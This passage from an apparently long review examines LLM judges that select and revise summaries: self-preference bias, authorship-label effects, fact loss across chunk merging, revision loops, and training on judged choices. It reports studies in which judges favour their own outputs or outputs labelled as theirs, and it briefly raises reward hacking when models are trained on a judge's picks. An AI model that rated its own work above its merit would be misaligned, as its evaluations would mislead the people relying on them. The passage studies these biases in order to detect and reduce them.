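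Consistency doesn't show that a judge is accurate. A judge that always chose the longer summary, or always answered "Equal", would be perfectly consistent. Zarei and colleagues' judges also often disagreed with each other about individual pairs of summaries. Even after the researchers combined the judgments from both orders, Cohen's kappa between any two judges was only 0.29 to 0.52.

### Do judges prefer their own summaries?

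A model that writes candidates and then judges them may favour its own. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, reported this for news summaries. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 each compared their own summaries with those of the other models and of people, using 1,000 articles each from XSum and CNN/DailyMail. For each pair of models, the two judges' preferences for their own summaries added up to more than 100%, so at least one judge was overrating its own work.

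Panickssery and colleagues suspected that the models recognized their own writing. GPT-4 could distinguish its summaries from others with 73.5% accuracy, and GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 exceeded 90% after training on 500 examples. Models that were better at recognizing their own summaries also preferred them more strongly. The researchers took this correlation as evidence that recognition causes self-preference, but acknowledged that it isn't proof.

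Later results are mixed. In *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested judges on six kinds of document in English and Chinese. They compared the score each judge gave its own summaries with the average score from other judges. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated its own summaries higher than the other judges did, while Llama 3.1 70B rated its own lower.

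Zarei and colleagues could test for self-preference only in GPT-OSS-120b, the one model that both wrote and judged summaries, and they found none. With forced choice and the article first, its summaries won 55.1% of comparisons when it was the judge and 55.3% when the other three models were. The difference was at most 1.5 points in all four versions of the test. GPT-4o-mini, which wrote none of the summaries, favoured Qwen3's by 13 to 16 points more than the other judges did. A judge can therefore strongly favour one generator even without self-preference.

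Several differences between the studies could explain the conflict:

- **Quality.** GPT-4 usually wrote better than Llama 2 7B, so a fair judge would also have chosen its summaries more often.
- **Length.** Panickssery and colleagues standardized punctuation and capitalization but not length. A model that writes long summaries and likes long summaries will seem to favour itself. Zarei and colleagues removed most of this effect.
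- **Strictness.** Min and colleagues compared scores, so a judge that is lenient towards everyone could seem to overrate its own work unless the calculation corrects for this. Strictness doesn't affect a choice between two summaries.

A judge's general preference for machine-written text can also be mistaken for self-preference. Fang and colleagues' judges rarely chose the human summary, even when the alternative came from a different model with only 1 billion parameters. However, the newer judges that Liu and colleagues tested mostly preferred human summaries. In a pipeline, every candidate is machine-written, so a general preference for machine style would not favour any one of them.

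### Separating quality from bias

A fair measure of self-preference has to subtract the wins a model deserves. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, treat a judge's score as true quality plus a bias towards its own text. The chance that judge A prefers its own response to B's is then

σ(A's lead in quality + A's bias)

where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability, with σ(0) = 0.5. A panel of three other models estimates how often A should win, and the difference is the DBG score:

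DBG = A's win rate by its own verdicts − A's win rate by the panel's verdicts

For example, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own responses 52.3% of wins against Llama-3.1-70B, Llama gave Qwen's responses 50.0%, and the panel gave them 54.5%. By the panel's measure, Qwen underrated its own responses by 2.2 points and Llama overrated its own by 4.5. Comparing the two judges only with each other would have suggested that Qwen favoured itself by 2.3 points. The panel is a stand-in for human opinion, and it agreed with people on 74 of 100 pairs of responses from Llama-3.1-70B and the smaller Llama-3.1-8B. The larger model's overall win rates were closer, at 66% by the panel's verdicts and 63% by people's.

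A weak judge can get a high DBG score without being biased. Suppose a small model deserves to win 8% of comparisons but can't tell good answers from bad, so it votes at random. It picks its own answer 50% of the time, which gives a DBG score of 42 points. The smallest model in Chen and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5-0.5B, scored 41.7. Random voting could produce a result like this, although the 8% is an invented figure and the tests didn't include summaries.

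In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) add a control to separate self-preference from ordinary judging mistakes. They take cases in which the judge's own output is worse than a competitor's and measure how likely the judge is to vote for its own. They then replace the judge's output with one from another model that also lost to that competitor, and measure again. A weak judge will make mistakes in both situations, so only the difference counts as self-preference. When they repeated four earlier studies with this control, an average of 89.6% of the apparent self-preference disappeared.

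One of those studies was by Panickssery and colleagues. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 gave their own worse summaries a 47 to 50% chance of winning, 18 to 23 points lower than the chance they gave other models' worse summaries, so by this measure they were biased against themselves. Each estimate rests on only 59 to 173 summaries, and GPT-5 judged which summaries were worse. The other models' summaries may also have lost by smaller margins than the judge's own, which would make the judge look harsher on its own summaries than it is. These results weaken the 2024 finding for news summaries but don't rule out self-preference in general, which Roytburg and colleagues still found on other tasks, especially for the larger Qwen2.5 models.

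Judges may also favour models from their own family, such as those made by the same company. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) tests for this bias and cites earlier studies that found it. A pipeline that excludes each model's vote on its own summary may therefore still need a judge from a different family.

### A generator that also judges

Suppose models A and B each summarize a document, and A chooses between the summaries. Without bias, A would score its own summary 6.5 and B's 7.0. If A gives its own writing a 1-point bonus, its summary scores 7.5 and wins. The bonus changes the outcome only when B's summary would otherwise lead by less than 1 point.

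The normal model from the theory section shows the effect over many documents. As before, the true difference in quality between the two summaries has a standard deviation of 1, and the judge's error has a variance of 3. The table gives the average improvement over choosing a summary at random. All the figures are original calculations with invented inputs.

| Bonus for A's own text | A's summary returned, if A and B are equally good on average | Gain if equally good | Gain if A is better by 1 | Gain if A is worse by 1 |
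|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 69% | 0.18 | 0.46 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 84% | 0.12 | 0.50 | −0.02 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.03 | 0.50 | −0.37 |

When the models are equally good, a bonus of 1 changes the returned summary for 19% of documents but lowers average quality by only 0.02. Most of the changes happen where the judge's scores were already close. Counting how often a model chooses its own summaries can therefore exaggerate the harm to readers.

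If A is the better writer, the bonus helps because it stops an unreliable judge from switching to B too often. But a bonus of 2 makes the pipeline slightly worse than a coin toss when A is the worse writer, so the bonus is dangerous when a weak generator also serves as the judge.

The simplest protection is to use a judge that wrote none of the candidates. A developer with a panel like Chen and colleagues' could instead estimate the bonus and subtract it, but could also let the panel choose the summaries directly.

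### Labels and explanations

When the prompt names each summary's author, a judge can favor its own work without recognizing its own style. Panickssery and colleagues found that when they swapped the source labels on XSum summaries, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched to the summary labelled as their own. The researchers found no clear effect on CNN/DailyMail or with Llama 2.

Tapwal and colleagues tested whether judges' explanations also follow labels. For each document, one model wrote two summaries with the same content. The researchers labeled summary 1 as the work of an LLM and summary 2 as the output of an older method that copies sentences from the source. They then swapped the labels or replaced them with uninformative ones. The table shows how many times in 1,000 pairs each judge chose summary 1 when the prompt asked only for the better summary.

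| Judge | No labels | Summary 1 labelled as the LLM's | Labels swapped | Uninformative labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 540 | 1,000 | 800 | 960 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 470 | 860 | 760 | 680 |
| Mistral-7B | 550 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 460 | 750 | 750 | 230 |
| Zephyr-7B | 510 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 920 |

Labels changed the verdicts, but the judges did not simply favour the summary marked as an LLM's. When the labels were swapped so that summary 2 had that mark, all five judges still chose summary 1 more often than they had without labels. Something else about the labelled prompts must have pushed them towards summary 1.

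The evidence about explanations is also weaker than it first appears. Tapwal and colleagues compared explanations with and without labels in cases where the verdict stayed the same, and report an average difference of 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (as different as possible). By their formula, the two explanations would be nearly opposite in meaning. That is implausible when both explain the same verdict, so the scale may not be the one they describe. They also found that the wording matched the label about 43% of the time for Mistral, 25 to 35% for Llama, and at most about 10% for the others. Since 50% would mean no lean either way, the explanations changed with the labels but did not generally follow them.

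The judges were more stable when the prompt made them first write notes on each criterion, with supporting quotations, and then score the summaries using only those notes. Without labels, they called 82 to 94% of the pairs ties. Two people who checked 100 pairs called 94 and 92 of them ties, so the high rate was reasonable. Revealing the true labels changed 5 to 22% of verdicts, compared with 75 to 85% under the other prompts. Listing the criteria without requiring evidence made the judges more vulnerable to padding than the plain prompt did. Zarei and colleagues found a similar pattern. Judging by criterion usually increased disagreement under forced choice, while analysing each summary first reduced it if "Equal" was available.

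The best evidence for hiding authorship comes from a test that didn't use summaries. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), ten recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, chose sets of 20 story elements from a shared list of 200. The models wrote no text that could reveal their style. Seven of the ten scored their own sets higher on average. The overall preference disappeared after the researchers adjusted for set quality and judge strictness and excluded two judges that put at least 81% of their ratings on two neighbouring scores.

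They then told the judges, sometimes falsely, that a set was either "your own selection" or from "another language model". On a 7-point scale, sets labeled "own" averaged 4.9 and sets labeled "other" averaged 4.5, regardless of who had chosen them. All ten judges scored sets higher with the "own" label.

A pipeline should therefore give candidates neutral names, as Fang and colleagues' 2024 pipeline did, and leave out hints such as "your previous draft". This takes no extra effort and removes a cue unrelated to quality. A convincing explanation from the judge is not enough to show that its verdict is based on the summary's content. Changing the labels and checking whether the verdict changes is more informative.

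Neutral names don't hide a model's style. Chen and colleagues had another model rewrite both responses in the same style, which cut Llama-3.1-8B's DBG score from 18.7 to 7.2 points. A pipeline could show the judge rewritten summaries and return the winner's original version, so readers never see mistakes introduced by the rewriting. But rewriting would also hide real differences in clarity, so it makes sense only when the judge is choosing on content.

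## When selected summaries are used again: chunks, revision and training

If a pipeline returns its chosen summary and stops, a wrong verdict affects only that summary. Many systems reuse the chosen summary as input to a longer summary, a draft to revise or a training example, so one wrong choice can affect every later step.

### How facts get lost between chunks and the final summary

A pipeline for long documents often summarizes each chunk and then merges the chunk summaries. If a chunk summary keeps a given fact with probability 0.9, and the merge then keeps it with probability 0.8, the fact appears in the final summary with probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. A second merge at 0.8 would lower this to 0.58. If a fact appears in two chunks, and their summaries keep or drop it independently, at least one keeps it with probability 0.99, so it appears in the final summary after a single merge with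 probability 0.99 × 0.8 = 0.79.

Selection after the merge cannot bring back a fact that the chunk summaries dropped. If the merge step sees only those summaries, all its candidates will lack the fact. A judge with the whole document might notice the gap but would have nothing better to choose. *From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory* (2026), a paper on how AI systems store past text, expresses this with a rule called the data processing inequality:

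I(A; Z) ≤ I(A; X)

A summary cannot contain more information about the answer to a later question than the original text does, so a step that uses only the summary is limited to the information the summary kept.

The next table gives an original calculation of how much selection could add, using the invented rates above. Each step handles ten important facts and produces four candidates, which keep or lose each fact independently. A perfect judge picks the candidate with the most facts. The weaker judge achieves 25% of the possible gain, about as much as SummScore did on CNN/DailyMail.

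| Where the pipeline selects | Facts that reach the reader, weaker judge | Facts that reach the reader, perfect judge |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 72% | 72% |
| Chunk summaries only | 74% | 79% |
| Merged summaries only | 75% | 83% |
| Both | 76% | 90% |

Selection helps more at the merge because that step loses more facts. Selecting with the weaker judge saves only about 4 facts in 100, even when it is done at both steps.

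Some measurements of what summaries lose come from AI agents, which often store summaries of earlier conversations as memory. In *From Lossy to Verified* (2026), a system that answered questions from such summaries alone got 378 of 1,540 wrong. In 41% of those errors, the summary had left out the necessary information. In others, it had replaced a specific detail with a vague one, such as "Sweden" with "her home country". *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) argues that exact numbers and exceptions are lost first. For example, a summary may record that a drug works against several related enzymes but omit how strongly it acts on each.

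*Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026) estimates how much is lost when agents pass summaries up through several levels. A two-level system keeps 57.1% of the findings that a single-level one keeps, a three-level system 32.6%, and a four-level system 18.6%. The last two figures are the square and cube of the first, so they look like projections that assume the same loss at every level. The underlying data record whether an agent mentioned a web search result in its next step. An agent may skip a result because it is irrelevant, so the loss of important facts could be smaller.

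### How an invented claim gets through

Suppose a chunk summary says that a bridge will reopen on 10 July, when the document says 10 June. If the judge checks candidates only against the chunk summaries when they are merged, the wrong date will look well supported, and a candidate with the right date would look unfaithful. Fang and colleagues' pipeline has this weakness because its second stage treats the joined summaries as the source.

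Small error rates add up over many chunks. If 5% of chunk summaries contain an invented claim, the summaries of a nine-chunk document will include at least one such claim 37% of the time. Halving the rate to 2.5% lowers this to 20%. The best time to check a chunk summary is before the merge, when the judge has to read only one chunk to verify it.

Another remedy is to give the merge step some of the original text. Ou and Lapata (2025) tested this in *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, using novels and court cases of more than 100,000 tokens, cut into chunks of 8,000. The table shows results for novels with Llama 3.1 70B. PRISMA measures how well the facts in a summary match those in a human summary, and AlignScore measures consistency with the source.

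| What the merge step receives | PRISMA | AlignScore |
|---|---|---|
| Chunk summaries | 42.2 | 57.8 |
| Chunk summaries and key sentences from the source | 45.6 | 58.5 |
| Key sentences only | 23.5 | 59.7 |
| Passages cited by the summaries, without the summaries | 21.8 | 78.4 |

Source text helped as a supplement but not as a replacement. Summaries built from passages alone stayed close to the source but often covered minor details, such as casual dialogue. A selector that used only AlignScore would choose these summaries, even though they match the human summaries worst.

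Ou and Lapata also checked individual claims in summaries of one novel. Adding key sentences raised the share of correct claims from 59.1% to 72.7%. These percentages are consistent with 22 claims per summary, which would make the difference only three claims.

A pipeline can also list the claims in its chunk summaries and look for any that are missing after the merge. *ReadingMachine* (2026) describes a system that does this for collections of documents. The number of apparently missing claims stayed high and tended to rise over repeated passes. Some were probably false alarms, because the check can flag a claim as missing when the synthesis has absorbed it into a more general statement.

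### Revising a summary until the judge approves

A judge's comments can also guide a rewrite. *LLM-ReSum* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a loop in which a model writes a summary and an evaluator scores it from 1 to 5 for clarity, accuracy, coverage and overall quality, with a short reason for each score. If every score is at least 4, the loop returns the summary. Otherwise, the model rewrites the summary using the document and the evaluator's comments. After at most three rounds, the loop returns the version whose lowest score is highest.

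This last step selects by ordinary pointwise scoring. As printed, the algorithm scores the first draft and the first two revisions but not the third, so it cannot return the third revision.

To find a suitable evaluator, Nguyen and colleagues compared 14 automatic metrics and several LLM judges with human ratings on seven datasets. The judges were three models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, used separately or as a panel. On SummEval, a majority vote of the three correlated at 0.84 with human ratings of accuracy, compared with 0.65 for the best older metric. On scientific papers from arXiv, the best panel reached 0.40, while SummaC, an older consistency metric, reached 0.70. For coverage of government reports, the panels' correlations were close to zero, while the best older metric reached 0.58.

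Nguyen and colleagues attribute the poor results to document length and report that the government documents average 27,631 words. But they also report an average of 105 words for XSum's one-sentence summaries, which are usually about 20 words long. Their figures are probably character counts, which would make the government documents about 4,600 words long. In that case, the judges failed on texts that most current models can easily process in full.

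Some of these correlations also seem to be based on rankings of whole systems, not of summaries of the same document. On the arXiv dataset, the older metrics' correlations are all multiples of 1/33, as Kendall's tau would be for a ranking of its 12 systems. An evaluator that ranks systems well may still be poor at telling whether a revision improved one summary.

### What revision gained

The next table shows scores before and after the loop. They appear to come from the LLM evaluator, not from people. Low-scoring drafts are those that started below 4.

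| Dataset | Accuracy, all summaries | Accuracy, low-scoring drafts | Coverage, low-scoring drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 4.49 to 4.51 | 3.20 to 4.25 | 3.30 to 4.20 |
| Daily Mail | 4.52 to 4.52 | 3.83 to 4.17 | 3.00 to 4.17 |
| arXiv | 4.72 to 4.72 | 4.00 to 4.50 | 4.00 to 4.50 |
| PubMed | 4.59 to 4.59 | 3.00 to 4.00 | 3.33 to 4.00 |
| Patents | 4.09 to 4.10 | 3.00 to 4.00 | 3.67 to 4.00 |

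Nguyen and colleagues highlight gains of up to 33% in accuracy and 39% in coverage, but these apply only to the low-scoring drafts. If the other drafts didn't change, the CNN averages imply that about 2% of the CNN drafts were low-scoring.

Some of the improvement would occur even if the comments were useless. A low score is partly bad luck, so a fresh attempt will usually score higher. The loop also stops once a version reaches 4 on every criterion, so a lucky high score can end it, which is the winner's curse again. A useful control would be to rewrite the same low-scoring drafts without the evaluator's comments and have a different judge score the results.

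Human raters compared first drafts with revised versions for 90 documents and preferred the revised version 89% of the time overall, 97% for coverage, 62% for accuracy and 46% for clarity. The paper's text mentions three graduate student raters, but its results table lists 29 evaluators. The sampling is also unclear. If the loop revises only about one draft in 50, most pairs in a random sample would be identical, and raters could not have preferred one version so strongly. The study must have used a different sample or forced the loop to revise. If the revised summaries were longer, that could also explain their high marks for coverage without any gain in clarity.

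### Revising compared with choosing

Revision can add a fact that every candidate omitted, but it can also introduce a mistake. Selection can do neither, because it returns the winning candidate unchanged. The LLM-ReSum loop takes at most seven model calls: one draft, three evaluations and three revisions. Writing four independent candidates and scoring each takes eight. The two methods therefore need a similar number of calls for difficult documents, but revision needs only two when the first draft passes.

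Nguyen and colleagues compared revised summaries with first drafts, not with the best of several independent drafts, so their results don't show whether revising a draft is better than choosing among several. In Fang and colleagues' experiments, which used a general instruction to improve, extra rounds of rewriting usually lowered the scores. LLM-ReSum's specific criticisms may be more useful than that instruction, if the criticisms are correct.

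A pipeline could combine the two methods by revising only when the judge finds a specific problem, then comparing the revision with the original.

### Training PEGASUS on SummScore's choices

Selection takes extra time for every document, but training a model on its own selected outputs could make it write similar summaries without a selector. Ravaut and colleagues tried this with PEGASUS on 50,000 training articles from CNN/DailyMail. PEGASUS wrote 20 candidate summaries per article, SummScore chose one, and the researchers trained PEGASUS to make the chosen summary more probable. They then repeated the process with the improved model.

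To keep training from just reinforcing the model's existing tendencies, they first paraphrased some of the selected summaries. On CNN/DailyMail, they paraphrased the 25% that copied the most from the source. They appear to have chosen this share using test-set results, so human references may have influenced it.

| Stage | ROUGE-1, model alone | ROUGE-1, with SummScore |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 35.47 | 36.92 |
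| After round 1 | 36.68 | 38.75 |
| After round 2 | 38.17 | 39.49 |
| After round 3 | 38.47 | 39.76 |

Training alone added 3.00 points of the headline gain from 35.47 to 39.76, and another round of selection at the end added the other 1.29. The third round of training added only 0.30 points, so the benefit was levelling off.

After one round, the model without the selector kept 83% of the gain from selection on CNN/DailyMail, about two-thirds on XSum and WikiHow, and only 20% on SAMSum. A developer who can run only one round may therefore do better to keep the selector.

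Ravaut and colleagues do not report a version trained on randomly chosen candidates, which would show how much of the improvement came from SummScore's choices. The improvement could also come from the model learning to copy the start of the article. On CNN/DailyMail, SummScore's weights favour summaries that resemble the first three sentences, and those sentences alone score far above older unsupervised models. The human evaluation did not include the trained models, so it can't show whether readers would notice an improvement.

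### Training Llama on judged choices

Wu and colleagues, who tested judged agreement on general instructions, also used it to train models. They first trained Llama-2-13B on 3,000 conversations written by GPT-3.5. The model then wrote 12 responses to each of 3,000 new prompts, and Prometheus 2 7B scored each response against the others. The highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt formed a training pair. They ran three rounds, each with new prompts.

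The training method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), minimises this quantity for each pair:

loss = −log σ(β × [log(π(b) / π₀(b)) − log(π(w) / π₀(w))])

Here b is the best response, w is the worst, π is a response's probability under the model in training, and π₀ is its probability under a fixed reference model. σ turns any number into a probability, and β, set to 0.1, controls how much the comparison counts. The loss falls as the model in training raises the probability of b relative to w, compared with the reference model.

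The table gives the percentage of AlpacaEval comparisons that the 13B model won against GPT-4, adjusted for length.

| Version | Win rate |
|---|---|
| After basic training | 8.2 |
| Basic training on 12,000 conversations | 9.4 |
| Basic training, with judged agreement at each use | 13.6 |
| Three rounds on directly scored choices | 12.8 |
| Three rounds on judged agreement | 15.3 |

The final model gained 7.1 points and no longer needed a selector. Additional conversations added only 1.2 points, so the gain didn't come simply from more training examples. Direct scoring with the same judge gained 4.6 points, so the choice of selector also mattered. Training produced no substantial gain when ROUGE was the measure of agreement.

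The smaller 7B model rose from 5.2 to 8.9, below the 10.0 it reached by using judged agreement for each response. When Wu and colleagues trained it only to imitate the best responses, without the worst ones for contrast, it reached 6.5 after three rounds.

Training can quickly make up for the comparisons it requires. Three rounds take about 1.2 million comparisons, as many as selecting from 30 candidates by judged agreement would take for about 1,400 responses. This original estimate leaves out generating the candidates and running the training itself.

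Volunteers compared 60 pairs of responses and preferred the trained 13B model's in 28, the original model's in 6 and neither in 26. This is stronger support than the automatic scores alone, because people did the grading. But the prompts were general instructions, so the result may not apply to summaries.

### How an occasional bias becomes a habit

Without training, a selector's bias affects only which candidate wins. Training on the winners also changes the next set of candidates. Suppose a share p of a model's summaries contain padding, and padded summaries are otherwise just as good. The selector sees two candidates and, when only one is padded, chooses it 60% of the time. The share of padded winners is

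p² + 2p(1 − p) × 0.6

If 50% of the candidate summaries are padded, selection raises the share to 55%. It stays at 55% in a pipeline that never trains on its choices. If the model learns to reproduce the selected summaries exactly, the share rises to 65% after three rounds and 89% after ten. These figures are original calculations with an invented bias. As the share approaches 100%, even a new, unbiased selector can do little, because few documents still have an unpadded candidate.

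Consensus selection could also make useful details disappear. Suppose 40% of summaries mention a detail, and the pipeline always selects a summary that matches the majority of three candidates on whether to include it. If each round trains the model to imitate the selected summaries perfectly, only 20% would mention the detail after three rounds, even if it was correct every time.

The clearest sign of such a habit in these experiments is length. Wu and colleagues found that DPO training on judged agreement made responses longer in every round. Judged agreement already chose slightly longer responses than most other selectors, so training may have amplified that preference. Responses grew only slightly when DPO used choices from direct scoring, or when the model was trained to imitate the best responses under judged agreement. The larger growth therefore seems to come from combining judged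 agreement with DPO. The extra length isn't necessarily harmful, since the longer responses were also more detailed and the win rates were adjusted for length.

The evidence from SummScore is less clear. New word pairs, those that don't appear in the source, rose from 0.9% of the pairs in PEGASUS's summaries before training to 1.7% after three rounds, compared with 51% in human summaries. The model did not copy more over time, but the paraphrased examples may have prevented that. After each round, SummScore chose summaries with fewer new word pairs than the model normally produced, which suggests that selection alone would have encouraged copying. SummScore also came to rely more on similarity to the source. Its weights were refitted each round, and the share for BERTScore, which measures that similarity, rose from 43% to 81%, while the weight for avoiding repetition fell to zero.

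Wu and colleagues argue that their human check rules out reward hacking in their experiments, but a check of 60 pairs could easily miss an uncommon fault. The trained models kept roughly the same scores on four standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, so training did not cause a broad loss of ability. But those tests do not measure whether a model has begun to omit exceptions or invent details when summarizing. To detect that, a developer could have the model summarize the same documents after every round, then have people or a judge not used in training check the claims against the sources.
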